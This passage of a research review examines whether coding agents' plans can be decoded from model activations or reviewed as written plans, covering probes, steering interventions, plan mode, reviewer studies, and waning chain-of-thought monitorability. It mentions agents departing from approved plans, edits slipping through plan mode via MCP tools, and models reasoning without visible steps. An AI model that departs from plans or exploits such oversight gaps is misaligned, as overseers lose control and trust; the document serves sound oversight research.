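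They concluded that these predictors transfer between benchmarks largely by identifying problems on which the model tends to fail. This is clearest in the tests across programming languages, where the pooled AUC was 0.67 to 0.81 but fell to 0.58 to 0.64 when the predictors had to choose between solutions to the same problem. For one of the two models, no probe made this choice better than asking the model whether the solution was correct and using the probability of "Yes".

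Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*. They looked for a direction in the activations that separates correct programs from incorrect ones, trying 576 combinations of method, data and model, and found that no setup was consistently the best.

They also made pairs of programs that differed only in one small bug, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. On one benchmark, a direction fitted to these pairs separated them accurately but failed to rank model-written solutions to the same benchmark. There may be no single signal for correctness. Leaving the guard out of an otherwise sound averaging program is a different kind of mistake from misunderstanding the problem, and a probe trained on one kind may not detect the other.

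### Predictions before the model writes any code

Recording activations before the model writes anything avoids confusing current code with future code. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave 444 programming problems to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model, and recorded its activations at the last token of each prompt. The model then wrote a solution to each problem, and 178 passed the tests. A linear probe on the recorded activations predicted whether its solutions to new problems would pass, with an AUC of 0.88.

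Di Cicco checked whether the probe was simply picking up the length of the prompt, since problems with long descriptions may be harder. Length alone gave an AUC of 0.66. To remove its effect, Di Cicco fitted a straight line that predicted each activation entry from the prompt length, and kept only the difference between the real value and the prediction:

h′ = h − (a + b·n)

Here *h* is one entry of the activation vector, *n* is the number of tokens in the prompt, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted separately for each entry. A probe trained on the adjusted vectors still had an AUC of 0.84, so prompt length explains only a small part of the result.

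Problem difficulty could explain much more of it. The problems ranged from easy to hard, and the probe used only one attempt at each, so every pass-fail pair behind the AUC compares two different problems. A problem's text can also reveal a lot about its difficulty. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a study by Ge and colleagues that predicted success on SWE-bench Verified from problem descriptions, without using an agent's activations, with an AUC of 0.79. The benchmarks and models differ, so the scores aren't comparable. But a predictor that uses only the problem's text would have been a much stronger baseline for Di Cicco's probe than prompt length.

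Predicting success or failure also doesn't require a plan. A student may read an exam question and know immediately that they will get it wrong because no way of solving it comes to mind. Similarly, a probe might detect whether a problem resembles ones the model has solved before. In Rist's terms, this would suggest that the model can retrieve a plan, but not which one. Such a forecast could still help an overseer decide which tasks to watch closely.

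### Decoding an agent's next moves

All these probes predict whether code works, but none predicts how the agent will write it or which files it is about to change. Silva and colleagues' probe for broken tests comes closest to predicting side effects, but it can't identify the edit that will cause them.

Someone could test this on their trajectories by labeling each run with the first file the agent edited, or with the approach it took, and training a probe to predict that label from activations before the edit. Comparing attempts at the same task would keep the difficulty constant. The agent may already have named the file by then, so the baseline would be a person's predictions from reading the same trajectory up to that point.

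Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did decode actions, though in a much simpler task. The model GPT-OSS-20B received a complete text map of a grid and had to reach a goal by moving up, down, left or right, one square at a time. The researchers recorded its activations just before it started reasoning about its first move, and again after it finished reasoning but before it gave the move.

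A small neural network was trained to predict the next ten moves from each recording of activations. It predicted all ten at once, so it couldn't use its prediction of one move to help predict the next. The best version predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations recorded before reasoning, and 66.5% of the time from those recorded after it. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

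The activations from after reasoning also better predicted sequences of up to four moves, but those from before reasoning did better for five or more. The earlier activations predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's focus from the wider route to the next action. In a separate test, they reconstructed the contents of about 75% of the squares from the activations before reasoning, but only 60% from those after it.

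Random guessing is a weak baseline for a route, however. On an open grid with the goal below and to the right, a shortest route uses only "down" and "right". Someone who knew this and chose between the two at random would get five moves right about 3% of the time. The activations contain the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, so the general direction of the goal may explain some of the decoder's success. The advantage of the earlier activations also rests on few cases, since 7.3% of the 300 test runs is about 22.

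The decoder might have worked out a route itself from the map in the activations. Arghal and colleagues reasoned that a larger decoder would be better at this, so they compared networks with one, two and four layers. The four-layer network didn't consistently do better than the two-layer one. This is some evidence that the decoder wasn't working out the route itself, although a larger network may need more than the 3,000 training runs they had.

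By the end of its reasoning, the model assigned nearly all the probability to a single move, so its choice was practically settled. The decoder still predicted the move correctly only 66.5% of the time, so failing to decode a plan is weak evidence that there isn't one. Someone reading the model's reasoning might have predicted the move more accurately than the decoder did.

### Long-range probes without a clear result

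In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in a much smaller model, with about 0.3 billion parameters, that they had trained on sentences from an artificial grammar. They used probes to predict later tokens from all the activations in the opening of a sentence, with a separate probe for each distance ahead. The probes clearly beat chance only for the next token. Other probes predicted the model's later activations, with similar errors at every distance. The researchers considered the results inconclusive.

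The model may have had no long-range plan, since the grammar depends heavily on nearby tokens, or the probes may have been unable to find one among so many activations. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues argue that probe scores are also hard to interpret, because they depend on how easy the target is to predict. Suppose X is a random number between 0 and 10. One target is always 0, and another equals X half the time and is 0 otherwise. A probe given X predicts the first target perfectly, even though X contains no information about it, but makes mistakes on the second, about which X contains much more.

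They therefore preferred mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They compressed the activations into a small set of codes and counted how often each code *a* for the opening occurred with each code *b* for a later token:

I = Σ p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of codes and is zero when the two are unrelated. With the artificial grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens.

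The result was different for models trained on a path-finding puzzle. These models read a list of connections between numbered points and wrote a route from point 1 to point 2. In the short version, the route had two intermediate points, and the models' activations before writing it shared more information with the second intermediate point than with the first. The researchers suggest that the models might be working backward from the goal. They conclude that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task.

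The activations before the route and those during it can share mutual information without any plan, because both depend on the same puzzle. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use mutual information only to compare results within the same setup, not as a direct measure of planning.

Each puzzle had two correct routes and at least one dead end of the same length. When a model with standard training wrote one correct route, its earlier activations also carried information about the other. They carried 7.6 times as much information about this unused route as about a dead end in the short puzzles, and about 1.5 times as much in the long ones. This could mislead someone inspecting a coding agent, because a decoder might find a running total in the activations of a model that goes on to store the numbers in a list.

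Even a decoder that always predicted the right option wouldn't prove that the model had a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the examples of a model that always outputs the same token and one that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of their future tokens, but neither task requires planning. The paper therefore counts a representation as a plan only if it also helps cause the later output.

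## Changing the representation to see whether the code changes

In 2025, Zhichen Dong and colleagues showed that probes could predict features of a story before a model wrote it, and they took this as evidence of planning. Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen rechecked this claim in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* and demonstrated that a probe can predict what a model will write from information the model doesn't use when it writes.

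Hanna and Ameisen gave several models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. They used a small neural network to predict the animal from the activations at the end of the prompt. The predictions were accurate for some models, including the one Dong's group had used. They then took pairs of prompts that led to different animals and replaced all the activations at the last token of one prompt with those from the other. If those activations determined the animal, the model should have switched to the other prompt's animal. It did so less than 10% of the time in every model they tried, and usually kept the original animal.

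Perhaps the first sentence made some animals more likely than others, and the model used it only when it had to name one. The words before the animal weren't specific to it either. One model wrote about "a small, curious fox", but many other animals could be small and curious.

### Planning and improvisation in a rhyme

Most experiments of this kind follow one that Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

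A model could improvise this line, choosing one word at a time and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could plan the line by choosing "rabbit" first and then writing words that lead to it. Lindsey's group found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

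Lindsey's group could also inject a feature for an unrelated word, such as "green", and get a line that ended with it. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) notes that injected words appeared in 70% of 25 poems, and that the intervention worked only at the line break. The group found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on Claude because its weights aren't public, so they have turned to open models.

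Hanna and Ameisen drew two conditions for a latent plan from this example. The first, forward planning, requires an internal representation that causes the model to produce a particular word or concept more than one token later. The second, backward planning, requires the same representation to also cause the model to write text that prepares for that word or concept. A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin". But the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was called, so the example doesn't show backward planning.

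The averaging program allows a similar test. Suppose a model writes "count = 0" because it already represents the final division. Removing that representation should then remove both the line and the division. If the division disappears but "count = 0" stays, the model may have written the line just because it often follows "total = 0".

### Searching for plans in Python programs

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for plans in Gemma-2-2B, a small model with about 2 billion parameters, as it worked on short Python exercises from the MBPP benchmark. They tested sparse autoencoder features, each of which has a direction *d* in the model's activations, against two criteria.

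The first criterion, future-token encoding, asks whether a feature promotes a token that the model will write later. The researchers multiply the feature's direction by the matrix *U*, which the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token it knows:

scores = U · d

The feature passes if the later token is near the top of the list (in the top ten in their examples). This test shows which tokens the feature would promote, but not whether it has any effect.

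The other criterion, precursor influence, tests for an effect. The researchers subtract the direction from the residual stream at an earlier token and let the model continue from there:

h′ = h − α · d

*h* is the original activation vector and α sets the strength of the change. The feature passes if the next token changes, at least one token between it and the later token changes, and the later token no longer appears.

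A feature that passes both tests counts as planning. If a feature promotes the later token but has an effect only when the researchers suppress it just before that token, it counts as improvisation. The standard for planning is looser than the one for backward planning, because it requires the words in between to change but not to lead up to the later token.

Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so a text of 100 tokens gives more than 40 million combinations to test. The researchers narrowed the search in five steps:

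1. They chose a token that the model was about to write, and found a small set of features that could recover at least 60% of the model's prediction with all the others set to zero. This left 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature and position.
2. They kept the features that promoted a token the model wrote later, and grouped those that had the same layer, position and later token. A group had about 50 members on average.
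3. They suppressed each group at several strengths and checked for the three changes.
4. For each group that passed, they worked backward to find the earliest position where suppression still removed the later token.
5. They tested the remaining features just before the later token, to identify improvisation.

The search requires knowing what the model went on to write, so in its current form it can find a plan only afterward. The researchers think a live version is possible.

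#### Sorting a list by its second value

In one exercise, the model had to sort a list of school subjects and marks by mark. It had written "return sorted(marks" and was about to write a comma. These are the endings with and without the intervention:

```
return sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])    # normal
return sorted(marks)                        # "1" suppressed
```

Python counts from 0, so "x[1]" is the mark, the second value in each pair. Features promoting that "1" were already active eight tokens earlier, when the model was about to write the comma. When the researchers suppressed them, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma. The shorter program still runs, but it sorts by subject name and so puts English first, whereas the test requires the subject with the lowest mark to come first.

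Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model writes the comma because it is planning to write "1". The evidence is weaker than it looks because the changed next token closes the bracket, which ends the line. This automatically removes the "1" and the code leading up to it, so the three required changes amount to one. The features may also represent "second value", a phrase from the task description. Without that information, the model would have no reason to add a sorting rule. In that case, the features would still influence the code, but as a record of the request rather than a plan for a later token.

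#### Two other exercises

In another exercise, the model had to compute the *n*th tetrahedral number, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. It normally wrote this formula. When the researchers suppressed features for the "2", it wrote a coherent but wrong function that called itself and added 1.

The search traced this plan back to the word "find" in the instruction to "find the nth tetrahedral number". But the model processes text from left to right, so at "find" it hadn't reached "tetrahedral" yet and couldn't have been planning this formula. The suppression at "find" therefore didn't disturb a plan for the "2", though features at later positions might still be part of one. There is also some doubt about what the researchers suppressed, since the paper's main text gives the token as "2" and its appendix gives it as "1", which was already in the code.

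In the most interesting exercise for programming plans, the model had to write code that finds the largest number that can be made from a list of digits. Given 1, 2 and 3, the answer is 321. The model normally began with "digits.sort()", which puts the digits in ascending order, and then joined them from last to first.

With features for "sort" suppressed, the model wrote a loop that checks each digit and keeps the largest so far. Given the same digits, this program returns 3. It fails the tests, but it is a standard way to find the largest item in a list. Soloway would have recognized both versions as programming plans, and suppressing one group of features switched the model from one to the other.

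Even so, the model need not have represented either solution as a whole. The word "sort" comes just after "digits" and a full stop, so the features encoded a word only a couple of tokens past the next one. With "sort" suppressed, the model began with "max_num = 0", a line that usually starts a search for the largest item. Planning one word can be enough to select a whole routine if the model can work out the rest as it writes.

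#### Planning and improvising by task

Nainani and colleagues applied the method to 60 exercises that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B could solve. They could classify only 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They then gave these 24 exercises to the base model, which lacks the extra training to follow instructions.

| | Exercises | Solved by tuned model | Solved by base model |
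|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 13 | 13 | 7 |
| Improvisation | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The researchers chose exercises the tuned model could solve, so its perfect scores are uninformative and the base model's failures are more useful. On the tetrahedral exercise, the base model had features for the correct "2" but also for a minus sign, which led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula. They conclude that instruction tuning helps a model choose between plans but doesn't create the ability to plan.

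That is plausible, but the planning exercises may be harder, which would separate a weaker model from a stronger one even if neither planned. The sample is also small, and the researchers found no clear rule for when the model plans. The model sometimes switched between planning and improvisation within a single program.

### When an intervention only damages the model

The other 36 exercises got neither label. Some cases were ambiguous because the later token was already in the prompt. In a program that selects groups of numbers divisible by *k*, suppressing features for "for" produced invalid code, but those features might have been responding to the earlier "for" in the prompt.

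Other interventions turned the model's output into gibberish. Suppressing a minus sign in another part of the digits program produced a nonsensical line followed by dozens of quotation marks, and suppressing an opening bracket in the tetrahedral program produced a stream of the word "the". Both results technically pass the test for precursor influence, since the next token changed, the following tokens changed and the later token never appeared. An intervention strong enough to produce gibberish will usually pass. Nainani and colleagues excluded these cases and suggest screening for repeated or very improbable text.

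Mild damage from an intervention is harder to spot than gibberish, because the model might stop applying the sorting rule and still write valid Python. One way to check for such damage is to make a similar change to something unrelated, as Hanna and Ameisen did by altering the same number of randomly chosen features. An intervention that improves the output is also harder to dismiss as damage, so the base model's corrected formula is better evidence than the tuned model's broken ones.

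### Planning grows with model size

Hanna and Ameisen looked for plans in five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, using tasks where the right word depends on the one after it. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an", because "accountant" comes next. The two smallest models always chose "a". Performance improved with size, and the largest model correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time.

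The larger models had features for "accountant" that were active before they wrote the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, while amplifying random features did not. This meets both conditions, since the representation of a later word also shapes the word before it.

The smaller models' mistakes show that a model can compute an answer without planning for it. Given a prompt saying that there were five dogs and four had left, they would write "there are 1 dog", because they had computed the number but hadn't used it to choose the verb. Rist's student, working outward from a focal line, similarly wrote an addition before giving the total a starting value.

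Longer plans were much rarer. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of couplets with a proper rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for a different sound, the model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the rest of the new line didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original line had. The model was planning forward, but it showed little sign of planning backward from the rhyme to the words before it.

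They did find some features that seemed to be involved in planning a short phrase, such as "in the night". They tested these features by amplifying them while the models continued unrelated stories. Even in the largest model, only about 10% of the outputs were coherent, contained the chosen word and had the preceding words adjusted to fit it.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning. Even if a model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it before the model has to predict "accountant". In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, which might encourage planning. Developers use reinforcement learning heavily to train coding agents, so today's agents may plan more than these models did, but none of these experiments tested such an agent.

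### Models that encode a rhyme without using it

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared probing with intervention across 14 models from three families. Probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, especially in the larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme, such as activations from a line ending in "fear" while the model completed a line ending in "fright". They also did the same at the last word of the line.

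The table shows how often the model's second line took the other poem's rhyme when they replaced the activations at every layer.

| | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break. The other models seem to have used the last word directly when generating the rhyme, even though the line break contained the same information. The high figures in the first column aren't evidence of planning, because replacing everything the model has computed about "fright" is almost the same as changing the word in the poem.

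At the last word, Ma and Rui also replaced the activations with zeros or with activations from a sentence about the weather. Neither produced the other rhyme more than occasionally, so general damage can't explain the result. In Gemma-3-27B, they traced most of the effect to five attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. These heads copied the rhyme from the last word to the line break.

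This is a serious problem for anyone inspecting a model. In Qwen3-32B, a probe at the line break could often predict the rhyme correctly, but an overseer who intervened there would have almost no effect on the rhyme. If something else changed the rhyme later, the representation at the line break could still indicate the old one.

#### Disagreement over how common planning is

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) were more generous in *What's the Plan?*, calling planning "a universal mechanism" in models with at least 1 billion parameters. They tested 23 open models by taking the average difference in activations between two rhymes and adding it to the activations at a single token. After a line ending in "wing", one model normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward a different rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

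Maar and colleagues then checked whether the new words led up to the new rhyme. They removed the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. It chose the intended rhyme more often than chance, even though it had no first line to rhyme with. A phrase like "bathed in a golden" clearly makes "light" more likely, so this is reasonable evidence of backward planning.

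The disagreement is partly about where to intervene. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all the models, but steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. This fits Ma and Rui's result for Gemma-3-27B. Small models may use the sound of the last word throughout the next line without choosing a particular rhyme in advance. Nainani and colleagues looked for a particular word and found that Gemma-2-2B improvised its answer to the carrot line, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit."

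Jacopin's study shows how easily researchers can mistake improvisation for planning. Jacopin gave Gemma-2-2B a poem that stopped just before the final word and injected a feature for "around" at each token in turn. The probability of "around" rose from almost zero to 46%, but only when the feature was injected at the last token. Under Nainani and colleagues' definitions, an effect just before the word is improvisation. Jacopin first presented the result as a replication of Lindsey's planning location, then issued a correction in July 2026 saying that the line break had no causal effect in the models tested.

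### Interventions on code and tool use

*Solution or Skeleton?* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies a choice that affects a whole function. Given a function's name and description, a code model may write the solution or just a placeholder such as "# Your code here", as in a programming exercise. The researchers found the direction in the model's activations that separates the two cases and added it when the model was about to write real code.

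In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this switched 68 of 131 functions, while random directions of the same size switched only four. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, it switched 26 of 98, but random directions switched 20, so most of the effect there may have come from disturbing the representation at all, rather than from the particular direction used.

However, the preference for a placeholder appeared only in the later layers, at the point where the function's body began, so the choice wasn't planned in advance. The preference also depended heavily on the surrounding file. When a function with a placeholder came just before the task, Qwen3-14B left 98% of functions unfinished, compared with 5.5% without it. The models were mostly copying the earlier placeholder. An overseer could therefore learn a lot about this choice by reading the file, without looking at any activations.

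The closest experiment on agents concerns tool choice. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) describes work by Wu and colleagues, who took the average difference between two tools' activations and added it to a model's activations while the model was choosing from a menu. The model usually switched to the other tool and gave it the correct kind of arguments. This is useful evidence because calling a tool is an action, and the intervention produced a working alternative. But a model normally writes the tool's name before its arguments, so the arguments may have changed only because the name had. The tests also covered only single choices, not the long runs in which a coding agent does most of its work.

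*Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) studied longer sequences of actions. In one simulated household task, an agent took 33 steps without steering and fewer with it. The steering seemed to encourage early planning and placing objects. But a stronger tendency to put objects down could help an agent finish sooner without changing its plan, since it would put them down earlier whether or not it had thought about the later steps.

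### From one word to a whole loop

A programmer's plan for a running total covers several separate lines that have to fit together. The plans in these experiments are much smaller. "Accountant" comes one token after the article it affects, the "1" in the sorting program comes eight tokens after the comma, and a rhyme is about as far from the line break. Silva and colleagues' latent programming horizon is much longer, about 25 agent steps, but the evidence for it comes only from prediction.

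The order in which an ordinary language model writes code also doesn't show whether it has a plan. Human experts can write "total = total + number" first and go back to add "total = 0". A model that writes from left to right has to produce the starting value first, whether it has planned the loop or is just following a common pattern.

Text-diffusion models don't have this restriction, because they fill in and revise a whole block of text over several passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes one such model writing a function to find a section of a list. It wrote the function's name and the core of the loop before the tracking variables that belong above it. The same pattern appeared in many other programming tasks. This order, which is visible in the model's drafts, resembles the way Davies's experts wrote their focal lines early. But it doesn't show that the model had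 planned the variables when it wrote the loop.

To test for a whole-loop plan, a single intervention would need to change several separate lines. In the averaging program, that intervention would be swapping a running total for a stored list before the model starts writing. The starting value should change from "total = 0" to "numbers = []", the loop should store each number instead of adding it, and the last line should calculate the average from the list.

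Even with this result, the model could have planned only the first line, since a model that has written "numbers = []" will probably then fill the list. To rule that out, the researcher could force the model to begin with the same neutral lines in both cases and see whether the later code still changed. The digits exercise comes closest to this test, but the model's first line changed there too.

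## Reviewing an agent's written plan before it acts

None of the experiments on activations recovered a plan for a whole loop, let alone for a change to a large project. Developers who want to check a coding agent's plan in advance ask it to write one, and many coding tools now have a "plan mode" for this.

### How plan mode works

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, describes the usual sequence. The agent first reads files and runs commands to explore the project, without editing the source code. It then writes a plan, shows it to the user and asks how to proceed. The user can approve the plan, ask for changes, or open it in a text editor and rewrite it.

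Other tools work similarly. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes an agent that can also ask clarifying questions while it plans. Continue's *What is Plan mode?* describes a tool in which users manually switch the agent to its normal mode when they are ready for it to start.

The block on editing has exceptions. Claude Code doesn't enforce it in sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks. Continue removes the agent's built-in tools for editing files and running commands but leaves every tool connected through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for linking models to outside services. If one of those services is a database that accepts changes, the agent could presumably change it while still planning.

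The plan is usually a short document. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a tool in which a separate planning agent fills in seven sections, including the goal, the files to change, the steps, the risks and how to check the result. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined plan files in open-source projects and found that they most often covered steps, file locations and testing. The study suggests that a plan without all three is probably too vague to guide an agent.

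A plan can contain all three and still be a bad one. Suppose a user asks for the averaging program and the agent proposes this:

```
1. Create average.py. Read numbers in a loop until 99999.
2. Keep a total and a count, then print total / count.
3. Append each number to history.log.
4. Test with 4, 8, 99999. Expect 6.0.
```

The steps are clear and the test will pass. But the plan has no guard against empty input, and the user never asked for a log file.

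#### What approval changes

When a Claude Code user approves a plan, plan mode ends and the agent can start editing. The user also chooses how much to supervise the agent. One option is to approve each edit. Another is auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks any that, for example, go beyond the user's request.

So approval mainly changes the agent's permissions. The plan remains as text, and Oota and colleagues found that agents often don't follow their plans. A user who approves the plan above might get a program that stores the numbers in a list instead. That change would usually be harmless, but an agent could also depart from a plan in a more serious way.

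Claude Code also has an optional setting that lets the user approve a plan and clear the planning conversation at the same time. This presumably makes the plan more important, because the agent may have to rediscover any constraint it noticed while exploring but left out of the plan.

### How closely people read plans

Developers have practical reasons to review a plan. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) does so because a vague request could otherwise lead the agent to do "a ton of work" at considerable cost. Another finds code much easier to review when it follows their own specification. A third gives difficult plans to a second model, whose suggestions often improve them.

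People can get these benefits without reading a plan very carefully. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten people who work with coding agents. Six of them skimmed plans, limited the time they spent reading them, or simply approved them. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but checked the resulting code line by line. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect it later.

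That can be a sensible way to divide attention when the work is easy to undo, but it is less sensible when the agent might delete data or deploy a program to customers. Even with reversible work, one developer estimated that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. Another said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to keep pressing Enter.

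Reading the plans more closely wouldn't have caught every problem. One agent proposed a dependency that couldn't work because of a network restriction, which the plan didn't mention and another team had documented deep in its wiki. The interviewees often used a plan to check whether the agent had understood their request rather than whether the proposal would work, which they sometimes couldn't judge from the plan.

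#### A tool for challenging assumptions

Felder and colleagues then built Waypoint, a tool that presents a plan as a structured document instead of a block of chat. A reviewer can challenge an assumption, edit one phase or add a condition that the finished program must meet. The agent revises the plan in response, and the reviewer can repeat the process before authorizing any code.

Sixteen developers used both Waypoint and an ordinary plan mode in one of two coding agents, Claude Code or Codex. The researchers varied the order so that practice wouldn't favor one tool. When developers used Waypoint, more of their comments were about what the software should do and how to verify it, and fewer were about how the plan was presented. They also reported feeling more in control and readier to accept the work the agent proposed, though reviewing took longer.

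The change in what people commented on is encouraging. Feeling ready to accept a plan is harder to interpret, because it is an improvement only if the plan is good. The researchers had agents implement all 32 accepted plans and checked whether the developers' additions appeared in the code. This tests whether an agent follows a reviewer's requests, but not whether the reviewer asked for the right things. In the averaging example, the agent might implement a request for a clearer output message while the program still crashed on empty input.

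High approval rates are ambiguous in the same way. Felder and colleagues cite a study of HULA, a system that requires engineers to approve a coding plan before the agent starts. The engineers approved 82% of the plans that HULA successfully generated. Most of those plans may have been good, or the engineers may have read them quickly. Felder and colleagues also cite interviews with developers who treated the plan as a stand-in for the agent's actual work so that they could spend less effort reviewing the code. This is risky because agents often depart from their plans.

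#### Trust in plausible plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is a larger experiment that measured whether 248 people trusted the right plans. They used a simulated assistant based on GPT-3.5, a much older model than those in current coding agents. The six everyday tasks included booking a television repair and paying off a credit card from savings. Three tasks came with an imperfect plan.

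The experiment had four conditions. Participants could edit the plan before the assistant started, supervise each action as it worked, do both, or do neither. They also said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers counted this trust as calibrated if the participant trusted a plan that experts had rated 5 out of 5, or distrusted one with a lower rating. This standard is strict because a single wrong detail was enough to lower the rating, but such an error can matter a lot in a payment.

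In a study by He and colleagues, involvement helped people repair imperfect plans and fix mistakes during the work, but it didn't make their trust better calibrated. The researchers had expected people who edited plans to become more critical, as they might when debugging, and suspect that plausible plans misled them. Involvement also required more mental effort and lowered people's confidence in their decisions. In some tasks, participants' edits made the plan worse.

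Some of the flaws were hard to see in the text. The software turned each main step of a plan into only one action, so a step that described two actions could lose one of them. For example, the assistant might do only half of "Cancel Thursday's alarm and set a new one for the evening", even though it reads naturally as a single step. The researchers explained this rule in a tutorial, but someone reviewing a coding agent's plan may not know how the software will interpret it.

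Planning a program differs from moving money between accounts, and a modern agent probably makes fewer obvious mistakes, though those it does make may be harder to notice. The experiment is best taken as a warning that editing a plan and knowing whether to trust it are separate skills.

### Programmers judging assertions

The closest controlled experiment with programmers concerns assertions, which are lines of code that state a condition and raise an error if it is false. For example, "assert count > 0" stops the averaging program if nobody has entered a number. Assertions are small, precise statements of what a program should do, so some researchers hope people could review them instead of all the code.

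In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with a model-written assertion about its result. They had to assume the function was correct and decide whether the assertion described it correctly. The table shows how often they were right and how long they took on average.

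| | Correct assertions | Incorrect assertions |
|---|---|---|
| Judged accurately | 73.9% | 49.0% |
| Time when the judgment was right | 103.4 seconds | 123.0 seconds |
| Time when the judgment was wrong | 108.4 seconds | 97.1 seconds |

The programmers accepted about half of the incorrect assertions, and they were quicker to accept those than to reject the rest. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. More experienced programmers were no more accurate.

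In the most extreme case, the function returned the numbers that two lists have in common, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion compared this result with a list that could contain duplicates. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion compares it with [1, 1] and raises an error. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognized that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

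Explanations in plain English didn't improve programmers' accuracy overall, even when they were exact. Some left out a condition that the assertion checked, and programmers did significantly worse with these than with exact ones. They were also more confident with the incomplete explanations than with none, at 4.25 out of 5 compared with 3.99. This is worrying for plan review because a written plan can easily leave out details too.

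With these error rates, review would be a weak filter. Suppose programmers judged plans as accurately as they judged assertions, and 10 plans in every 100 were flawed. They would approve about 67 of the 90 sound plans and 5 of the 10 flawed ones. About 7% of the approved plans would then be flawed, compared with 10% before review. The programmers would also have sent back 23 sound plans.

People reviewing plans could do better or worse than these programmers did. A plan is in ordinary English, which is easier to read than a dense logical expression, but the programmers could compare each assertion with working code, and a plan reviewer has no code to check against. Half the assertions in the study were wrong, and reviewers who rarely see a bad plan may check less carefully. The assertions also came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the functions were short. Kaufman and colleagues expect more complex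 code to make the problem worse, but they didn't test this.

### Plans without visible reasoning

A reviewer who can't tell from a plan whether it is sound might look at the reasoning behind it. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text could show whether the agent considered empty input and decided to ignore it or never thought about it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective for detecting misbehavior than watching only a model's actions and outputs.

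This source of information is becoming less dependable. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

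In one test, the model had to solve mathematics problems without writing down any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve problems that would take such a student at most about six minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took.

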